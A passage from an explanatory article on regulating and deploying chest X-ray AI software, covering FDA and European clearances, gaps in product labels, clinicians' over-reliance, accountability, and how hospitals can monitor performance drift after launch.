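| qXR-Detect | January 2026 | Reading aid that marks suspicious areas in six categories |
| CXRDetectAI | July 2026 | Sorting of films with possible pneumothorax or effusion |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | September 2026 | Reading aid that marks four categories of finding |

According to the FDA, qXR-LN is for nodules found incidentally on frontal films. CXRDetectAI labels films "critical" or "routine", but according to the FDA document, its results are not for ruling out disease or for use as the sole basis for decisions. A hospital that sent patients home because their films were "routine" would be using CXRDetectAI outside its cleared purpose.

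DeepHealth's product is one of the first cleared chest X-ray tools built on a foundation model, a large network trained broadly and then adapted to particular tasks. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) lists the four categories of finding it covers: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the central chest, and abnormalities of the pleural space such as pneumothorax. Customers in Europe use the same model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year. According to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026), the American clearance is for adjunctive use, so a doctor still has to interpret the film. Despite the model's broad training, the clearance covers consolidation but not the diagnosis of pneumonia.

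Software that drafts whole reports is at an earlier stage. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool that would write preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The tool received the FDA's "breakthrough device" designation in June 2026, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for another company's software in November. The designation gives a company more help from the FDA during development and review, but doesn't allow it to sell the product. The patient's history will matter more for these tools, because a report's impression usually includes the likely causes of the findings.

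#### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also ties approval to an intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets out in the label, instructions and advertising. The instructions must name the indications, the patients and the intended users. A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets these rules, and for most diagnostic software an independent body must check this. Approval can extend to work without a radiologist. Oxipit's ChestLink, for example, received a CE mark in 2022 for autonomously reporting films without abnormalities.

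The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI in medical devices that need an independent check. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2027. Manufacturers must explain the system's limitations and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

Manufacturers in the United Kingdom must also state an intended purpose. Separate medical radiation regulations, known as IR(ME)R, require hospitals to record a clinical evaluation of each exposure and assign the duties involved to employers and health professionals. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists compliance with these rules and with data protection law among the obstacles to reporting without a human. According to Woznitza and colleagues, NICE, which advises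 the health service in England on treatments and technology, has not recommended any AI product for interpreting chest X-rays. One reason is that frequent false alarms could make readers ignore the software or stop looking carefully.

#### What the label leaves out

An approved label can describe the software's input accurately without stating what information is missing. The FDA's public summary of CXRDetectAI says that it analyses frontal films of adults, but not that it has no access to symptoms, blood tests or earlier films. The official indications for qXR-Detect don't mention this either. A specialist may infer it from the word "radiographs", but an emergency doctor could reasonably assume that software connected to the hospital's systems had also used the X-ray request.

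The full instructions for use may be clearer, so a buyer should read them and ask the manufacturer for a complete list of inputs. The hospital can then add a line beside the output, such as "Based on this image only. Symptoms, test results and earlier films not considered." This warning is easy to add, but by itself it probably won't change much about how people use the result.

### Over-reliance and responsibility

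Doctors who aren't radiologists have the most to gain from a reading aid and may find it hardest to notice its mistakes. The makers of qXR-Detect intend it for emergency and family doctors as well as radiologists. The FDA says users must not treat its output as the primary interpretation, but a doctor who is unsure about a film at night may have no other interpretation to start from.

In the study behind that clearance, 18 readers from these three groups read 301 films with and without the software, with the two readings at least 28 days apart. With the software, average sensitivity rose from 89% to 93% and specificity from 56% to 62%. These gains are useful, but averages can hide harm on the films the software gets wrong.

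Here is an invented example with 100 films:

| | Doctor alone | Doctor with software |
|---|---|---|
| 90 films that the software reads correctly | 72 right | 85 right |
| 10 films that the software misreads | 8 right | 3 right |
| All films | 80 right | 88 right |

The doctor improves by eight points overall but makes five new mistakes by following the software. If most of the ten misread films came from patients lying down in intensive care, that ward could be worse off with the software.

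Before launch, a hospital can test whether the software's mistakes mislead its doctors. Its own doctors would read a set of films, including enough that the software is known to have misread, first alone and then with the output. The important result is how often a correct reading becomes wrong after doctors see the output, measured separately for radiologists and other doctors. Some of the films should come with a history that contradicts the output, to check whether doctors still use what they know about the patient.

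Responsibility is hardest to assign when the history was available but nobody used it. Suppose a request mentions a kidney transplant and a fever, the software reports no abnormality, and a junior doctor sends the patient home with untreated pneumonia. The manufacturer may have described its product correctly, the doctor had the request, and the hospital designed the process that put the result on the screen. The article on autonomous reporting in the UK describes a lack of frameworks for deciding who is accountable for such errors.

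Whatever a court would decide, the hospital is in the best position to prevent this mistake, because it knows what information its records contain and can choose which films the software handles. It should name the person who must combine the output with the history, give that person enough time to do it, and record that it was done. If the output can trigger an action before anyone has read the request, the hospital has in effect decided that the history doesn't matter for that action, and it should be able to defend that decision.

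### Signs of failure after launch

A model can become less accurate when a hospital changes its X-ray machines, even if the model's code stays the same. In the CXRDetectAI test, specificity for pleural effusion was 97.9% on films from Samsung machines and 81.0% on films from Fujifilm machines. If a hospital replaced Samsung machines with Fujifilm ones and these figures held, false alerts would rise from 21 to 190 per 1,000 patients without an effusion. The model's manufacturer attributes the difference to the way Fujifilm machines render the image. Specificity for pneumothorax was 100% on the Fujifilm machines, so the hospital would have to check each finding separately.

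Updates can change the model too. The FDA has approved a plan that lets the maker of qXR-Detect retrain it on new films and replace the main part of its network with a different design. The maker must test each new version, lock it before release and notify users. It can't test the new version on every hospital's patients, so a hospital should keep a set of local films and use them to rerun its silent test after each update.

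The number of alerts on each ward is the easiest thing to monitor, because counting them doesn't require a radiologist. If a ward normally has 50 alerts a week, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about √50, or 7. A week with more than 71 or fewer than 29 is more than three standard deviations from normal and worth investigating. The count can stay the same while the model gets worse, so the hospital also needs to check samples of films with and without alerts.

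| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| Alerts rise suddenly on one ward | New scanner, software update or different patients |
| Alerts fall almost to zero | Whether images still reach the software |
| Fewer alerts turn out to be true | Threshold, scanner settings and how common the condition is now |
| Most true alerts concern treated patients | Whether the model is responding to drains |
| Staff dismiss alerts more quickly | Too many false alarms |
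| Doctors change correct readings to match the output | Training and the way the screen shows the result |
| Later scans reveal missed cases of one kind | A subgroup on which the model performs poorly |

Missed cases are the hardest to count because nothing draws attention to them. If radiologists review n randomly chosen films that the model called normal and find no missed cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3 / n, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 films would therefore rule out a rate above about 1%. A hospital might want to rule out a rate above 0.1% before letting a model report films by itself, which would take about 3,000 films with no misses.

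The hospital should draw these samples separately for high-risk groups, where models can perform worse. It should compare the model's results with later CT scans and diagnoses as well as with a second reading of the film. A reviewer who sees only the film will agree with the model that a transplant patient's lungs are clear, even if that patient comes back two days later with pneumonia.
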